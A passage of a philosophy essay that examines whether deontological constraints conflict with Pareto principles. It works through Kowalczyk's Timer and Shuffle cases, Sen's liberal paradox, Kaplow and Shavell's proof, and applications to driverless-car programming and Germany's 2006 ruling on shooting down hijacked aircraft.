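But Kowalczyk thinks the argument fails at the third step. Suppose the agent knows that pressing *a* will lead them to press *b* and *c*, and that if they don't press *a*, they will press nothing. They are then choosing between pressing all three buttons and pressing none, which is the same choice as in Opaque Footbridge. An ex-post deontologist will refuse to press *a*, and Hare cannot simply assume that they should press it regardless of what they will do next.

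*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* calls this reply bizarre. It argues that pressing *a* gives the agent no new options, and that it is hard to see how a right act could become wrong because it might lead to other right acts of the same kind. Neither point does much to refute the reply. Someone who cannot stop at one drink has a good reason to refuse the first, even though drinking it gives them no new options. And an ex-post deontologist can deny that pressing *c* is right once the agent has pressed *a* and *b*, because pressing *c* then makes it certain that somebody will die stopping the trolley for the others.

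The essay's remark about a fourth button, which lowers a stick that presses the other three, is more helpful. If the agent may press the three buttons one after another, it would be odd to forbid using the stick. Pressing them with the stick is a single act, much like pushing the lever. So the last two steps look sound, and the dispute is about whether the agent should press the buttons one after another.

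### A circle of choices

Kowalczyk's repaired argument compares the options two at a time, as if each pair were the only options available. Pressing *a* is better for A than pressing nothing, and affects nobody else. Pressing *a* and *b* is better for B than pressing just *a*. Pressing all three is better for C than pressing just *a* and *b*. But ex-post deontology says that the agent should press nothing rather than press all three. If "<" means that the agent should choose the option on the right when the one on the left is the only alternative, this gives

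none < *a* < *a*, *b* < *a*, *b*, *c* < none.

Philosophers call this a deontic cycle. It is uncomfortable but not contradictory, because each verdict concerns a separate choice between two options. Harman (2015), in *Review of The Limits of Kindness*, raises a similar worry about Hare's morphing argument, which compares acts in different predicaments. Joe is better off if you cheat him out of a job than if you cut off his arm because nothing else will save his life, yet only the amputation is right. To show that the cycle does harm, one has to put all its options into one situation.

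### The Timer Case

Kowalczyk does this by adapting an argument that Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz made against cyclic preferences. A timer now controls who moves to the second track, and the agent has a chance to stop it every half hour.

| When the agent stops the timer | Who moves | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor suffers a mild trauma | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
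| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent can work out what to do by starting at the end.

- **13:30.** Stopping moves A, and letting the timer run moves nobody. Only A is affected, so the agent should stop it.
- **13:00.** The agent expects to move A at 13:30. Stopping now would move B as well, which is better for B and makes no difference to A or C. So the agent should stop it.
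- **12:30.** The agent expects to move A and B at 13:00. Stopping now adds C, so the agent should stop it.
- **12:00.** The agent expects to move all three at 12:30. The alternative is to stop now and move nobody. More than one person is affected, so one-person ex ante Pareto does not apply, but ex-post deontology tells the agent not to move all three. So the agent should stop the timer at once.

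Two people then die and the survivor suffers a trauma. The agent has violated sequential Pareto, because the same two people would have died and the survivor would have been unharmed if the agent had never touched the timer.

The argument has four premises:

1. Ex-post deontology treats the choice at 12:00 in the same way as Opaque Footbridge.
2. One-person ex ante Pareto is true.
3. The agent expects to act permissibly in the future if they have acted permissibly so far.
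4. Sequential Pareto is true.

The wording of the third premise matters because an agent who is still waiting at 13:30 has already passed up three chances to stop. If passing up each one was a mistake, it is not clear why anyone should expect the agent to behave well now. Kowalczyk therefore argues by contradiction, which avoids having to predict that someone who has already acted wrongly will then act well. Suppose the agent may permissibly wait until 13:30 and then stop. They have then done nothing wrong by 13:00, so at 13:00 they expect to stop at 13:30. But this expectation makes it wrong not to stop at 13:00, so waiting was not permissible.

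Sophisticated choice doesn't help here, because an agent who plans around their later choices stops at noon. A resolute ex-post deontologist could decide at noon never to touch the timer. But at 13:30 they would have to leave A with a 2/3 risk of death when they could halve that risk without making anyone worse off. It is hard to see how they could justify this to A.

### Is anyone killed at noon?

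A deontologist could question the step at 12:00. In Opaque Footbridge the push itself kills someone, but letting the timer run at noon kills nobody, and any killing would happen at 12:30. Tarsney suggests in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that deontology evaluates choices one at a time. For example, a person may not tell a lie now even if that is the only way to avoid a situation in which they would tell five equally bad ones. Someone who accepts this might also deny that the constraint against killing requires them to traumatize a person at noon to prevent their own act at 12:30.

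This deontologist lets the timer run. At 12:30 they expect to move A and B at 13:00 anyway, so their choice now affects only C, and they move all three. One person dies and nobody suffers a trauma. This avoids violating sequential Pareto, but it has the same result as pushing the lever. If they still refuse to push the lever, the constraint protects a person from one large act but not from the same thing done in stages.

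### When does using someone begin?

Other deontologists may have doubts about 13:00. Many of them object to the push because it uses a person to stop the trolley, and the buttons do this only in combination. If the timer moves only A and A falls, the trolley that A stops would otherwise have hit only sand, so A's death helps no one. If the timer moves A and B, there is a 2/3 chance that one of them falls and stops a trolley heading for the other. If it moves all three, someone is certain to fall and save two people.

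This suggests a consistent view on which the agent moves A alone, because moving A is like a risky operation, and refuses to add B or C. In the Timer Case they stop at 13:30. There is no trauma, and they break the cycle by rejecting the claim that pressing *a* and *b* is better than pressing *a*. But by declining to halve B's risk at 13:00, they have also rejected one-person ex ante Pareto.

| Who was on the first footbridge | If only A moves | If A and B move |
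|---|---|---|
| A | A, B and C die | A and C die; A's fall saves B |
| B | C dies; sand saves A | B and C die; B's fall does what the sand would have done |
| C | B dies; sand saves A | Nobody dies; sand saves A and B |

Moving B never makes A worse off. In the top row, A falls whether or not B is moved, and the only effect of moving B is that A's fall saves B. It would be strange to let B die just so that A's death helps no one. In the middle row, B loses a life that B would otherwise have kept, but this was the risk in moving B, and the gamble was a good one for B.

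The deontologist can also say that being used is bad for the person used. Moving B then makes the top row slightly worse for A, so two people are affected and one-person ex ante Pareto does not apply. This reply would defeat the argument for pushing the lever only if being used added at least as much harm as death itself. In the Timer Case, however, even the slightest harm from being used stops the reasoning at 13:00, so Kowalczyk needs the stronger claim that dying as a trolley stop is no worse for the victim at all. This may well be true. Even if it is not, few people would leave B with twice the risk of death to spare A a one-in-three chance of a slightly worse way to die. But they would then be weighing B's interests against A's, which the argument was meant to avoid.

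### Does helping someone require consent?

One-person ex ante Pareto has no consent condition. Suppose A calls out from the suitcase and asks the agent not to move it. Kowalczyk would count overriding A's wishes as a harm to A. But moving the suitcase also raises A's chance of survival by a third, so the principle would still require it unless overriding A's wishes was about as bad for A as losing a third of the value of A's life. Most deontologists would reject this kind of weighing. A competent patient may refuse an operation, and the surgeon is not supposed to calculate whether the refusal outweighs the benefit.

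They can add that the principle applies only if the person has not refused. This seems right, but it does not solve their problem in the Timer Case, where A, B and C might all be unconscious, or might each have asked the agent to press their own button. If all three have asked, the ex-post deontologist has a new difficulty, because whoever falls when all three move has agreed to that move. The deontologist has to say that the person agreed to a risky rescue, not to serve as a shield for others. These are different, but the person's own chance of survival is 2/3 either way, and someone who would accept the move alone has no self-interested reason to withdraw when the others move too.

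### "Causal fetishism"

Kowalczyk thinks that anyone who rejects one-person ex ante Pareto in the Timer Case is guilty of "causal fetishism", or caring more about an impersonal pattern of causes than about the one person the choice affects. In Transparent Footbridge, an agent who refuses to kill A can answer this charge, which people sometimes make against deontologists, by credibly saying that they care about A. An agent who refuses to take an additional 1/3 chance of killing A in the Timer Case cannot credibly say this, because taking that chance is in A's interest.

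A reader commenting on *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* answers the general complaint by saying that of course deontology sometimes leaves people worse off in expectation, since this is just what deontology claims. That is a fair answer when the complaint is about Opaque Footbridge, but it is less adequate when the survivor is certain to suffer a trauma that helps nobody.

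Harman offers deontologists a better answer. She calls the person in the gorilla suit Sam and points out that killing Sam does not give Sam a 2/3 chance of survival. We can give the same name to whoever is on the first footbridge. Sam's risk of death is 0 with no buttons pressed, 1/3 with one, 2/3 with two and 1 with all three. So the agent can refuse, for Sam's sake, to press all three.

This is a good reason not to move everyone, at least for people who think Sam's complaint counts in addition to those of A, B and C, but a poor reason not to move just one person. Button *a* moves only A, who is probably not Sam, and the agent knows that moving A halves A's risk. Pressing *a* also passes Mahtani's stricter test, which the lever failed, as long as we leave out the people the button cannot affect. So the appeal to Sam supports the two judgments that Kowalczyk exploits, that helping one person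 is right and that helping all three in the same way is wrong.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives deontologists a reason to think these judgments belong together. On the theories he defends, constraints apply to acts, not states of affairs. Some of these theories start from the demands people can make on each other. Others start from the idea that persons call for respect, which we show by acting toward them in certain ways rather than by maximizing some good. Tenenbaum also thinks that risk changes what kind of act someone performs, not the probability that they perform the same act. A deontologist could then describe moving A alone as a risky rescue, and moving all three as turning one person into a shield for two. Caring about this difference is not fetishism, just as someone who refuses to read a friend's diary cares about more than paper and ink.

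I think this answers the charge when the agent has to choose between all three buttons and none. It even gives the deontologist a reply at noon. If the agent stops the timer immediately, the survivor is Sam, the person on the first footbridge, whom the agent would otherwise have killed at 12:30. The agent can say that the trauma was necessary to save Sam's life. But Sam will naturally ask why the agent did not leave the timer alone, since Sam would then have had neither the trauma nor the fall. The only answer is that the agent would not have been able to resist moving all three at 12:30, because moving C would by then have been a favor to C that affected nobody else.

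### Two skiers

Even when nobody gains from being killed, deontologists have trouble with acts that seem permissible one at a time but impermissible together. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on different paths down a mountain. Each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the agent can prevent it only by shooting that skier. The agent's moral theory allows killing a skier who means to kill the ten, but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. The agent can't tell which kind either skier is.

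Many deontologists would let the agent shoot if the probability that the skier is innocent is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each of two skiers independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. The agent may shoot either skier. But if they shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is over the threshold. The theory seems to allow each shot but forbid the pair. If the agent can hit both skiers with one bullet, the theory might even forbid firing one bullet but allow firing two.

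Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the threshold view escapes this problem if the constraint rests on what each individual may object to. Each skier can object to a 9% risk of being shot while innocent, and shooting the other skier does not raise that risk. Nobody faces the 17% risk, so nobody can object to it, and the number of bullets makes no difference.

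This reply is convincing about the skiers but awkward for an ex-post deontologist in the buttons case. If only A, B and C may object, none of them has an objection to any button, and so none has an objection to all three. The deontologist therefore has to let Sam object as well. The same issue can arise with the skiers. If the agent knows that exactly one of them is innocent, each has only a 50% chance of being innocent, but shooting both is certain to kill "the innocent skier". A deontologist who lets Sam object should presumably let this skier object too.

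Tarsney solves the problem by making whether a combination of choices is permissible depend on whether each choice in it is. If the agent may shoot each skier, the agent may shoot both, and one bullet can carry out both choices. But if the agent can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and its total risk is over the threshold. Tarsney admits that letting the agent shoot both with one bullet only if the agent could also have shot them separately is very counterintuitive. The same view would let the agent press all three buttons but not push the lever, even though the result is the same.

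*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) argues that a probability threshold faces insurmountable obstacles, and that deontologists would do better to fit their theory into decision theory. In a simple version of this approach, killing an innocent person is bad by a large but finite amount *W*, and saving ten people is good by an amount *S*. The agent may shoot a skier who has probability *p* of being innocent if *pW* is less than *S*. The agent may shoot both skiers if 2*pW* is less than 2*S*, which is the same condition. This removes the dilemma, but Tarsney complains that it also removes most of what was distinctive about deontology.

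Let *L* be the value of a life. Pressing *a* has a 1/3 chance of killing A and gains A a third of a life on average, so the agent should press it if *W*/3 is less than *L*/3. Pressing all three buttons is certain to kill someone and saves one life on balance, so the agent should press them all if *W* is less than *L*. Anyone who forbids pressing all three because *W* is greater than *L* must also forbid pressing *a*, and with it any operation that has a 1/3 chance of killing a patient who would otherwise have a 2/3 chance of dying. Hardly any deontologist forbids such operations. Deontologists could ignore *W* when the patient is the only one who stands to gain, and count it in full when a death saves other people. But then pressing *a* is right and pressing all three is wrong, and the cycle returns unless they also refuse to add B or C.

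## The shuffled footbridge: the conflict with Pareto when nothing is unknown

Deontologists might blame this conflict on uncertainty. Moving A to the second track is a gamble, and an agent who refuses can say that A may already be safe. Deontologists could then give up ex ante Pareto and keep a more modest principle about what actually happens to people.

Kowalczyk calls the resulting view minimally Paretian deontology. On this view, if an option's outcome is best for everyone, one should choose it, even if that means breaking a constraint. Otherwise the constraint holds. Suppose the rescuer at the flooding mine knows that Anna and Ben are both about to drown. Opening a sluice would send all the water into Anna's chamber. Ben would live, and Anna would die no sooner than she would have anyway. Under minimally Paretian deontology, the rescuer should open the sluice, because this is better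 for Ben and no worse for Anna.

The view still forbids the push in Opaque Footbridge, because whoever is on the footbridge would have lived. It also avoids the Timer Case, since it doesn't require the agent to risk A's life just because the odds favor A. It permits killing only when the agent knows that the victim loses nothing, and it seems hard to object to a killing that is worse for nobody.

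### The Shuffle Case

Kowalczyk argues against this view with a version of Transparent Footbridge in which the three people change places in a known order. A is on the footbridge first, then B, then C, and then briefly A again.

Every hour on the hour, the agent can leave, which stops the shuffle and lets the trolley hit the two people then on the track. At half past each hour, the agent can push a button that topples whoever is on the footbridge, saving the other two. If the agent leaves at the start, A will live but suffer a mild trauma.

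This gives the agent seven options. In the table, the agent should choose each option after the first over the one in the row above when only those two are available.

| Option | Who lives | Why choose it over the option above |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait until A is back on the footbridge | A | |
| (b) Push C at 12:30 | A and B | C dies anyway, and B is saved |
| (c) Leave at 12:00, with C on the footbridge | C | It avoids killing C |
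| (d) Push B at 11:30 | A and C | B dies anyway, and A is saved |
| (e) Leave at 11:00, with B on the footbridge | B | It avoids killing B |
| (f) Push A at 10:30 | B and C | A dies anyway, and C is saved |
| (g) Leave at 10:00, with A on the footbridge | A, with a trauma | It avoids killing A |

Option (a) is in turn better than (g), because it spares A the trauma and changes nothing for B or C. The verdicts therefore form a deontic cycle, like those about the buttons, but without any probabilities:

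a < b < c < d < e < f < g < a.

To find out what the agent will do, one can again start at the end.

- **12:30.** C is on the footbridge but will be back on the track when the trolley comes. Pushing C saves B and costs nobody anything, so the agent should push.
- **12:00.** The agent expects to kill C at 12:30. Leaving now would let A and B die, but C would live. Neither outcome is best for everyone, so the constraint applies and the agent should leave.
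- **11:30.** The agent expects to leave at 12:00, when A and B will die. Pushing B now saves A, and B dies either way. The agent should push.
- **11:00.** The agent expects to kill B at 11:30, so they should leave.
- **10:30.** The agent expects to leave at 11:00, when A and C will die. Pushing A now saves C, so the agent should push.
- **10:00.** The agent expects to kill A at 10:30, so they should leave.

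The agent leaves at 10:00. B and C die, and A suffers a trauma. If the agent had simply waited, B and C would still have died but A would have been unharmed, so the agent has violated sequential Pareto. Kowalczyk concludes that deontology cannot be even minimally Paretian.

### Where a deontologist could stop

The step at 10:30 is the easiest to question. The agent pushes A because A would otherwise die on the track, but A would die there only because the agent is going to leave at 11:00. If the agent did nothing all day, the shuffle would bring A back to the footbridge and A would live. The agent's plan to let A die in half an hour is a poor justification for killing A now. C's position at 12:30 is different, because C will soon be on the track even if the agent does nothing.

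A deontologist could therefore let constraints give way only when the victim would die if the agent did nothing more. The agent would then refuse to push A and, if still there at 11:00, would leave. B would live, and A and C would die. On this view, the agent no longer has a duty to traumatize A, but is still permitted to. At 10:00, the agent would be choosing between letting B and C die and letting A and C die, and the view doesn't forbid choosing the option that also traumatizes A.

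Leaving might also count as killing rather than letting die. Leaving at 11:00 strands A on the track, though A would have been safe if the agent had stayed and done nothing. Kowalczyk, citing Jeff McMahan's work on withdrawing aid, counts this as allowing harm. If it is killing, someone who objects to killing as such has much less reason to prefer leaving at 11:00 to pushing B at 11:30. But someone who objects only to using people as a means still has that reason, since nobody's body stops the trolley when the agent leaves.

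The timing of the choices matters less than it seems. Suppose the agent makes a single choice at 10:00 by pressing one of seven buttons, one for each option. Each option in which the agent kills nobody is then dominated in outcome: (a) by (b), (c) by (d), (e) by (f) and (g) by (a). In each of the other three options, the agent kills someone whom they could have left alive. No option is best for everyone, so minimally Paretian deontology, as Kowalczyk states it, leaves the constraint in force. An agent who obeys the constraint and picks (a) lets B die, although pushing C would have saved B without making anyone worse off.

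### Prude and Lewd

Economists had found similar conflicts long before the suitcase example. Amartya Sen described the most famous one in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, could read the only copy of a pornographic book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather have Prude read it and be corrupted.

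| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal thinks that people should decide for themselves what to read. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should settle it, so nobody reads it. If the choice is between nobody and Lewd, Lewd should settle it, so Lewd reads it. But both of them would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle this is better still:

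Prude reads < nobody reads < Lewd reads < Prude reads.

(A retelling quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) calls Prude's reading the book "their joint first preference". This is too strong, since Prude would rather nobody read it. The principle only puts Prude's reading above Lewd's.)

Sen proved that this problem is general. Suppose a rule for comparing outcomes has to work for any set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes. For some preferences, the rule will rank the outcomes in a cycle, leaving no best option.

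The Shuffle Case has the same kind of circle, with the constraint against killing in place of the right to choose one's reading. Prude and Lewd agree only because each has strong wishes about what the other reads, and a common liberal reply to Sen's problem is that such wishes shouldn't count. That reply doesn't work here, because A, B and C may each want only to stay alive.

### A small benefit for everyone

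Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who work on the economics of law, gave a short proof of a broader result in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). It applies to any method that ranks states of the world partly by something other than people's welfare, such as whether anyone has broken a promise or killed someone. Their 2004 reply, under the same title, restates the result for methods that give each complete description of the world a number. The method must also be continuous with respect to a single good, so that a small enough change in how much of it people have changes the number only slightly.

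1. If the method *F* counts something besides welfare, there are two states, *x* and *y*, in which everyone has the same welfare but *F*(*x*) is greater than *F*(*y*).
2. Change *y* by giving everyone a little more of the good. Call the new state *y*⁺.
3. If the amount is small enough, *F*(*y*⁺) is still below *F*(*x*), by continuity.
4. Everyone is better off in *y*⁺ than in *y*, and therefore better off than in *x*.
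5. So *F* ranks *x* above *y*⁺, although *y*⁺ is better for everyone.

For example, suppose *F* is total welfare minus 10 for each killing. In *x*, a trolley kills Anna by accident. In *y*, someone pushes her in front of it, and she and her two companions fare just as they do in *x*. If total welfare is 100 in both states, *F* is 100 for *x* and 90 for *y*. Now suppose that in *y* all three, including Anna, also had a better breakfast that morning, worth 1 to each. *F* rises only to 93 for *y*, so it still ranks *y* below *x*, although everyone is better off in *y*. Raising the penalty for killing doesn't help, because *F* would then rank *y* lower even if everyone gained more.

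The proof does not support utilitarianism in particular. A method that considers how equally welfare is spread can also pass the test, as long as it counts nothing but welfare. A method that gives independent weight to constraints fails. In *Notes on Welfarist Versus Deontological Principles* (2004), Kaplow and Shavell argue that social policy should give deontological principles no such weight, because following them sometimes makes everyone worse off. Sen's paradox can also be taken as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle instead. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Sen doubts that the principle holds in every case, while Kaplow and Shavell keep it and give up the rights and notions of fairness that conflict with it.

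### Acts, continuity and waivers

A deontologist can reply that *F* does not exist, because a rule against killing forbids an act without assigning a number to a world that contains a killing. Nozick made a similar reply to Sen in 1974. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agrees with Nozick and several other writers that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. On Nozick's account, Prude and Lewd each have a right to fix a different feature of the world, and neither right ranks outcomes. If both use their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. Both would have preferred the reverse, but there is no circle and nobody has done wrong.

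This is a good answer to both theorems as stated, but it doesn't help in the Shuffle Case, because the verdicts there are already about acts. Here "b < c" means that an agent who has to choose between pushing C and leaving should leave, and this doesn't presuppose any ranking of worlds.

Judging acts one at a time can create a conflict with Pareto. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) argues that if it is wrong to harm some people for a somewhat greater benefit to others, two acts can each be wrong although doing both is permissible. For example, one lever might crush Anna's finger and save Ben's hand, while another crushes Ben's finger and saves Anna's hand. Pulling either lever alone harms one person to benefit the other, but pulling both crushes a finger and saves a hand for each of them, which is better for both. A deontologist can say that an agent who will pull both levers may pull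 each, since both losses are then compensated, and Nozick's remark about overbalancing goods seems to support this. But that answer isn't available in the Shuffle Case, because C gets nothing in return for being pushed at 12:30.

Someone who does rank states of the world can deny continuity instead. But this rescues the Pareto principle only if even the smallest benefit to everyone outweighs the killing. In the breakfast example, the state with the killing must be better as soon as all three people get one extra crumb of toast. The killing can then break ties between states in which everyone fares equally well, but it can have serious weight only where people's interests conflict.

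Minimally Paretian deontology has this structure. It ignores the constraint when breaking it is worse for nobody and gives it full force otherwise. The Shuffle Case shows that this combination also leads to a circle. The case doesn't rely on continuity, because its outcomes need to differ only in lives and one mild trauma. So denying continuity avoids Kaplow and Shavell's proof but leaves the view open to Kowalczyk's.

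A third reply is that people can give up their rights. Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book if Lewd does not, in which case Prude would violate nobody's rights by reading it. The agreement is fragile because Prude would rather stop reading once Lewd isn't watching, and if Prude stops, Lewd would rather read the book. But if they keep to the agreement, a liberal has no grounds to object.

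C could also agree to be pushed. By 12:30 C would lose nothing by agreeing, since C is about to die on the track. But if the agent knows at 12:00 that C will agree, the constraint no longer gives the agent a reason to leave, and C can only hope to survive if the agent leaves. So C should refuse in advance, and A and B should refuse before their turns for the same reason. None of the three will agree to be pushed unless one of them is willing to die for the others.

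A deontologist can use this refusal to break the circle. If only C can give up C's right, then C's having nothing to lose doesn't entitle anyone to push C. So the agent must not push at 12:30, and "a < b" is false. The same goes for the pushes at 10:30 and 11:30. The agent can then wait all day without doing anything wrong, and nobody suffers a needless trauma. But this means abandoning minimally Paretian deontology, because B dies at the end of the day although the agent could have saved B without making C's day any worse. In the flooding mine, Ben likewise drowns unless Anna consents, even though he is next to a working sluice.

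### What the victim has reason to care about

The complaint that such a constraint serves nobody is old, and two recent critics have put it sharply. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay about Wilfred and the avalanche, adds a driver called Maria, who sees Wilfred ahead but can't yet tell whether saving her own life will require running him over or only not helping him. On the usual view, she must give up her life rather than run him over, but she need not give it up to help him. Carlsmith asks to whom this difference could matter so much. If Maria saves herself, Wilfred dies either way, and he has no preference between the two deaths. A rule that requires Maria to die would hardly serve her own interests.

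Carlsmith finds a moral rule alienating when it rests on nothing anyone has reason to care about. The rule against pushing C at 12:30 looks like such a rule, since C will be dead before long whatever the agent does. Carlsmith does not object to duties to friends and family, because people have reason to care about those relationships. Nor does Carlsmith demand that every moral distinction make outcomes better overall, and he allows that practical benefits may justify rules against killing.

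In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), Richard Chappell objects to moral constraints on behalf of the people whom a forbidden killing would save. Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and an agent could stop them by killing a sixth person. Chappell assumes that if this killing is wrong, everyone should prefer that it not happen. It follows that, if it is wrong, everyone should prefer the five killings to the one that would prevent them. Chappell then considers an agent who kills the sixth person but fails to stop the murderers. This outcome is surely no worse than six people each committing murder for no good reason.

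Suppose each ordinary murder is bad by 1, so five murders are bad by 5 and six by 6. A killing that prevents five murders has to be worse than 5, and a killing that fails to prevent them can't be worse than 6. So failure is worse than success by less than 1. Once the agent has killed the sixth person, five lives are at stake, but the deontologist has to treat saving them as less important than preventing one ordinary murder.

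Kieran Setiya, whom Chappell quotes, defends the preference for letting the five die by saying that "the damage has been done" once they can be saved only by killing an innocent person. Chappell answers that this confirms the problem, because it implies that little is gained by saving the five.

The argument assumes that one scale measures all these differences, and a deontologist who doesn't rank states of the world can reject the scale. Chappell would still ask what a bystander should hope for. One reader of the essay is willing to prefer the single killing but insists that it is wrong, on the grounds that how bad a situation is and how much wrongdoing it contains are separate questions. That position is consistent, and Harman has pointed out that one can wish for a result one may not bring about. But hoping that another person will commit murder is less comfortable than hoping that a gust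 of wind will topple a suitcase. Chappell also asks why the agent should care about avoiding a wrong that everyone else rightly wants done.

The best answer to both critics is that a right concerns how other people may treat someone, as well as how well that person's life goes. Suppose medical students practice an intimate examination on an anesthetized patient who never agreed to it and will never find out. The patient is no worse off in health or happiness, but most people would object strongly to being that patient. They care about who decides what happens to their bodies, and they don't need a theory about killing and letting die to do so. So this case is less vulnerable to Carlsmith's worry about circularity, that victims have reason to mind being wronged only if the act is already wrong. Thomson had the same kind of right in mind when she held that toppling someone off a footbridge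 infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm.

This concern can be fitted into the Pareto principle by counting the loss of control as a harm to C, which makes pushing C at 12:30 slightly worse for C and so no longer best for everyone. But if the fall is quick and the trolley is slow and painful, C does no worse on balance by being pushed, and the principle again requires the agent to push. Keeping the constraint therefore means holding that C's right binds the agent even when C would fare just as well or better overall without it.

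That is defensible, and the case of the anesthetized patient supports it, so it is more than a brute intuition. It also lets the agent tell C that nobody else was entitled to decide what C's body would be used for. But most people who object to the examination would presumably change their minds if it were the only way to save the life of someone in the next bed, and B is in that person's position at 12:30.

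## Driverless cars and AI models that act for people they cannot identify

Engineers who program a car for emergencies have to decide what it will do long before anyone knows who will be in its path. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) used an ex ante Pareto argument to defend some of these decisions. Its chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2006 had struck down a law that allowed the air force to kill some people to save others.

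### Programming before the crash

The commission considered software that minimizes the number of people a car kills or injures in a crash it can't avoid. It thought such software could respect human dignity "if the programming reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". When engineers write the program, nobody can tell whom it will sacrifice, so a program that lowers everyone's risk is at that point in the interest even of the people it later sacrifices. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but is still in everyone's interest.

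It then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It held that killing by an autonomous vehicle is always wrong, that nobody may offset lives against each other, and that nobody has a duty to die for others. One of its twenty rules prohibits offsetting victims but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

These claims are consistent if writing the program and killing someone are separate acts, and the commission's comparison with airbags suggests that it saw them this way. If an airbag malfunctions and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took all reasonable precautions. However, a car that steers toward one person to avoid three is working as its designers intended. The vaccine comparison has a similar weakness, because each child's dose is meant to help that child, while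 the person the car hits gains nothing from the swerve. The case for the program therefore depends entirely on people's prospects when the engineers write it.

Frick's decomposition test, which judges each voluntary act in a scheme separately, might allow the program, since nobody makes a further choice once the car is on the road. But if a remote operator had to approve each swerve, the operator would be choosing to kill a person visible on a screen, who would have a very strong complaint. The same collision could then be justifiable if the car acts alone but not if a human confirms it, even though most people would regard the human as a safeguard.

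### Hijacked aircraft

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon, if nothing else would stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the federal government had no authority to use military weapons in this way, and that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard would violate their rights to life and dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects to rescue others.

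The commission distinguished its case because nobody can yet identify the victims when engineers program a car. But nobody could identify the passengers when parliament passed the act either. The challengers were frequent flyers who feared they might one day be aboard such a plane, but they might equally have been on the ground beneath one.

Whether the act improved their prospects depends on how often the minister would be right. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the planes the minister would shoot down are really about to hit people, and that shooting one down kills everyone aboard and nobody on the ground. Let *a* be a person's chance of being aboard one of these planes, and *g* the chance of being in the place it is heading for. The person's risk of death is *a* with the act and *c*(*a* + *g*) without it, so the act is better for that person if *a*(1 − *c*) is less than *cg*. If the minister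 is right 90% of the time, the act is better for anyone who is less than nine times as likely to be aboard as to be in the place the plane is heading for. Pilots might not meet this condition. Their association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the court that interceptors can learn little about what is happening aboard a plane, and that the order to shoot might come too early.

An incident from 2003 suggests how easily this could happen. An armed man in a small plane circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities took about half an hour to establish that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once they had met his demands.

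The court did not base its decision on such odds. It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live. Besides, people on the ground usually could not be sure that the passengers were doomed.

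That uncertainty matters for the Pareto principle. If everyone aboard were certain to die within minutes, letting the plane reach its target would kill many people on the ground and gain the passengers only those minutes. If being shot down were also an easier death, waiting might even leave some people worse off and no one better off. That is not true if the passengers may still survive. But the court meant its argument from dignity to apply even if the facts were certain. It therefore accepted roughly the same loss as a rescuer at the flooding mine who lets Ben drown because Anna, who is about to drown anyway, has not consented.

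The court's statement that the passengers die as a means to save others does not fit Thomson's test, which is whether the rescue would still work if the victims were not there. Shooting down an empty plane would save the people on the ground just as well, and the court allowed the state to shoot down a plane that was unmanned or carried only the attackers. The passengers' deaths are therefore a side effect, like the death of the workman on the side track. The court's constraint is broader than a ban on using people, and it could easily cover a car that swerves into a bystander. A better distinction between the two cases is that the minister gives the order when a definite group of people is already aboard.

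### Who gains from a safer car?

The commission used several standards for risk. To license automated cars, it asked only that they cause less harm than human drivers, even if some people faced higher risks. Ex ante Pareto applies only if everyone gains, though some may gain more than others. The "in equal measure" standard is stricter still, because software that halved passengers' risks and lowered pedestrians' risks by a tenth would fail it, although everyone would be better off.

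A car that brakes sooner probably helps both passengers and pedestrians. But an unusually careful driver might lose more from software failures than they gain from faster braking. The commission opposed forcing people to use automated cars. Without such a requirement, this driver could keep driving manually, but pedestrians would still be exposed to other people's automated cars.

It is much harder for everyone to gain from a rule about whom to hit. Suppose a car is heading for two pedestrians and can avoid them only by steering into a wall, which would kill its one passenger. The yearly risks below are invented and are given per million.

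| | Chance of being one of the two pedestrians | Chance of being the passenger | Risk of death if the car drives on | Risk of death if it hits the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly walks | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Walks and drives | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mostly drives alone | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

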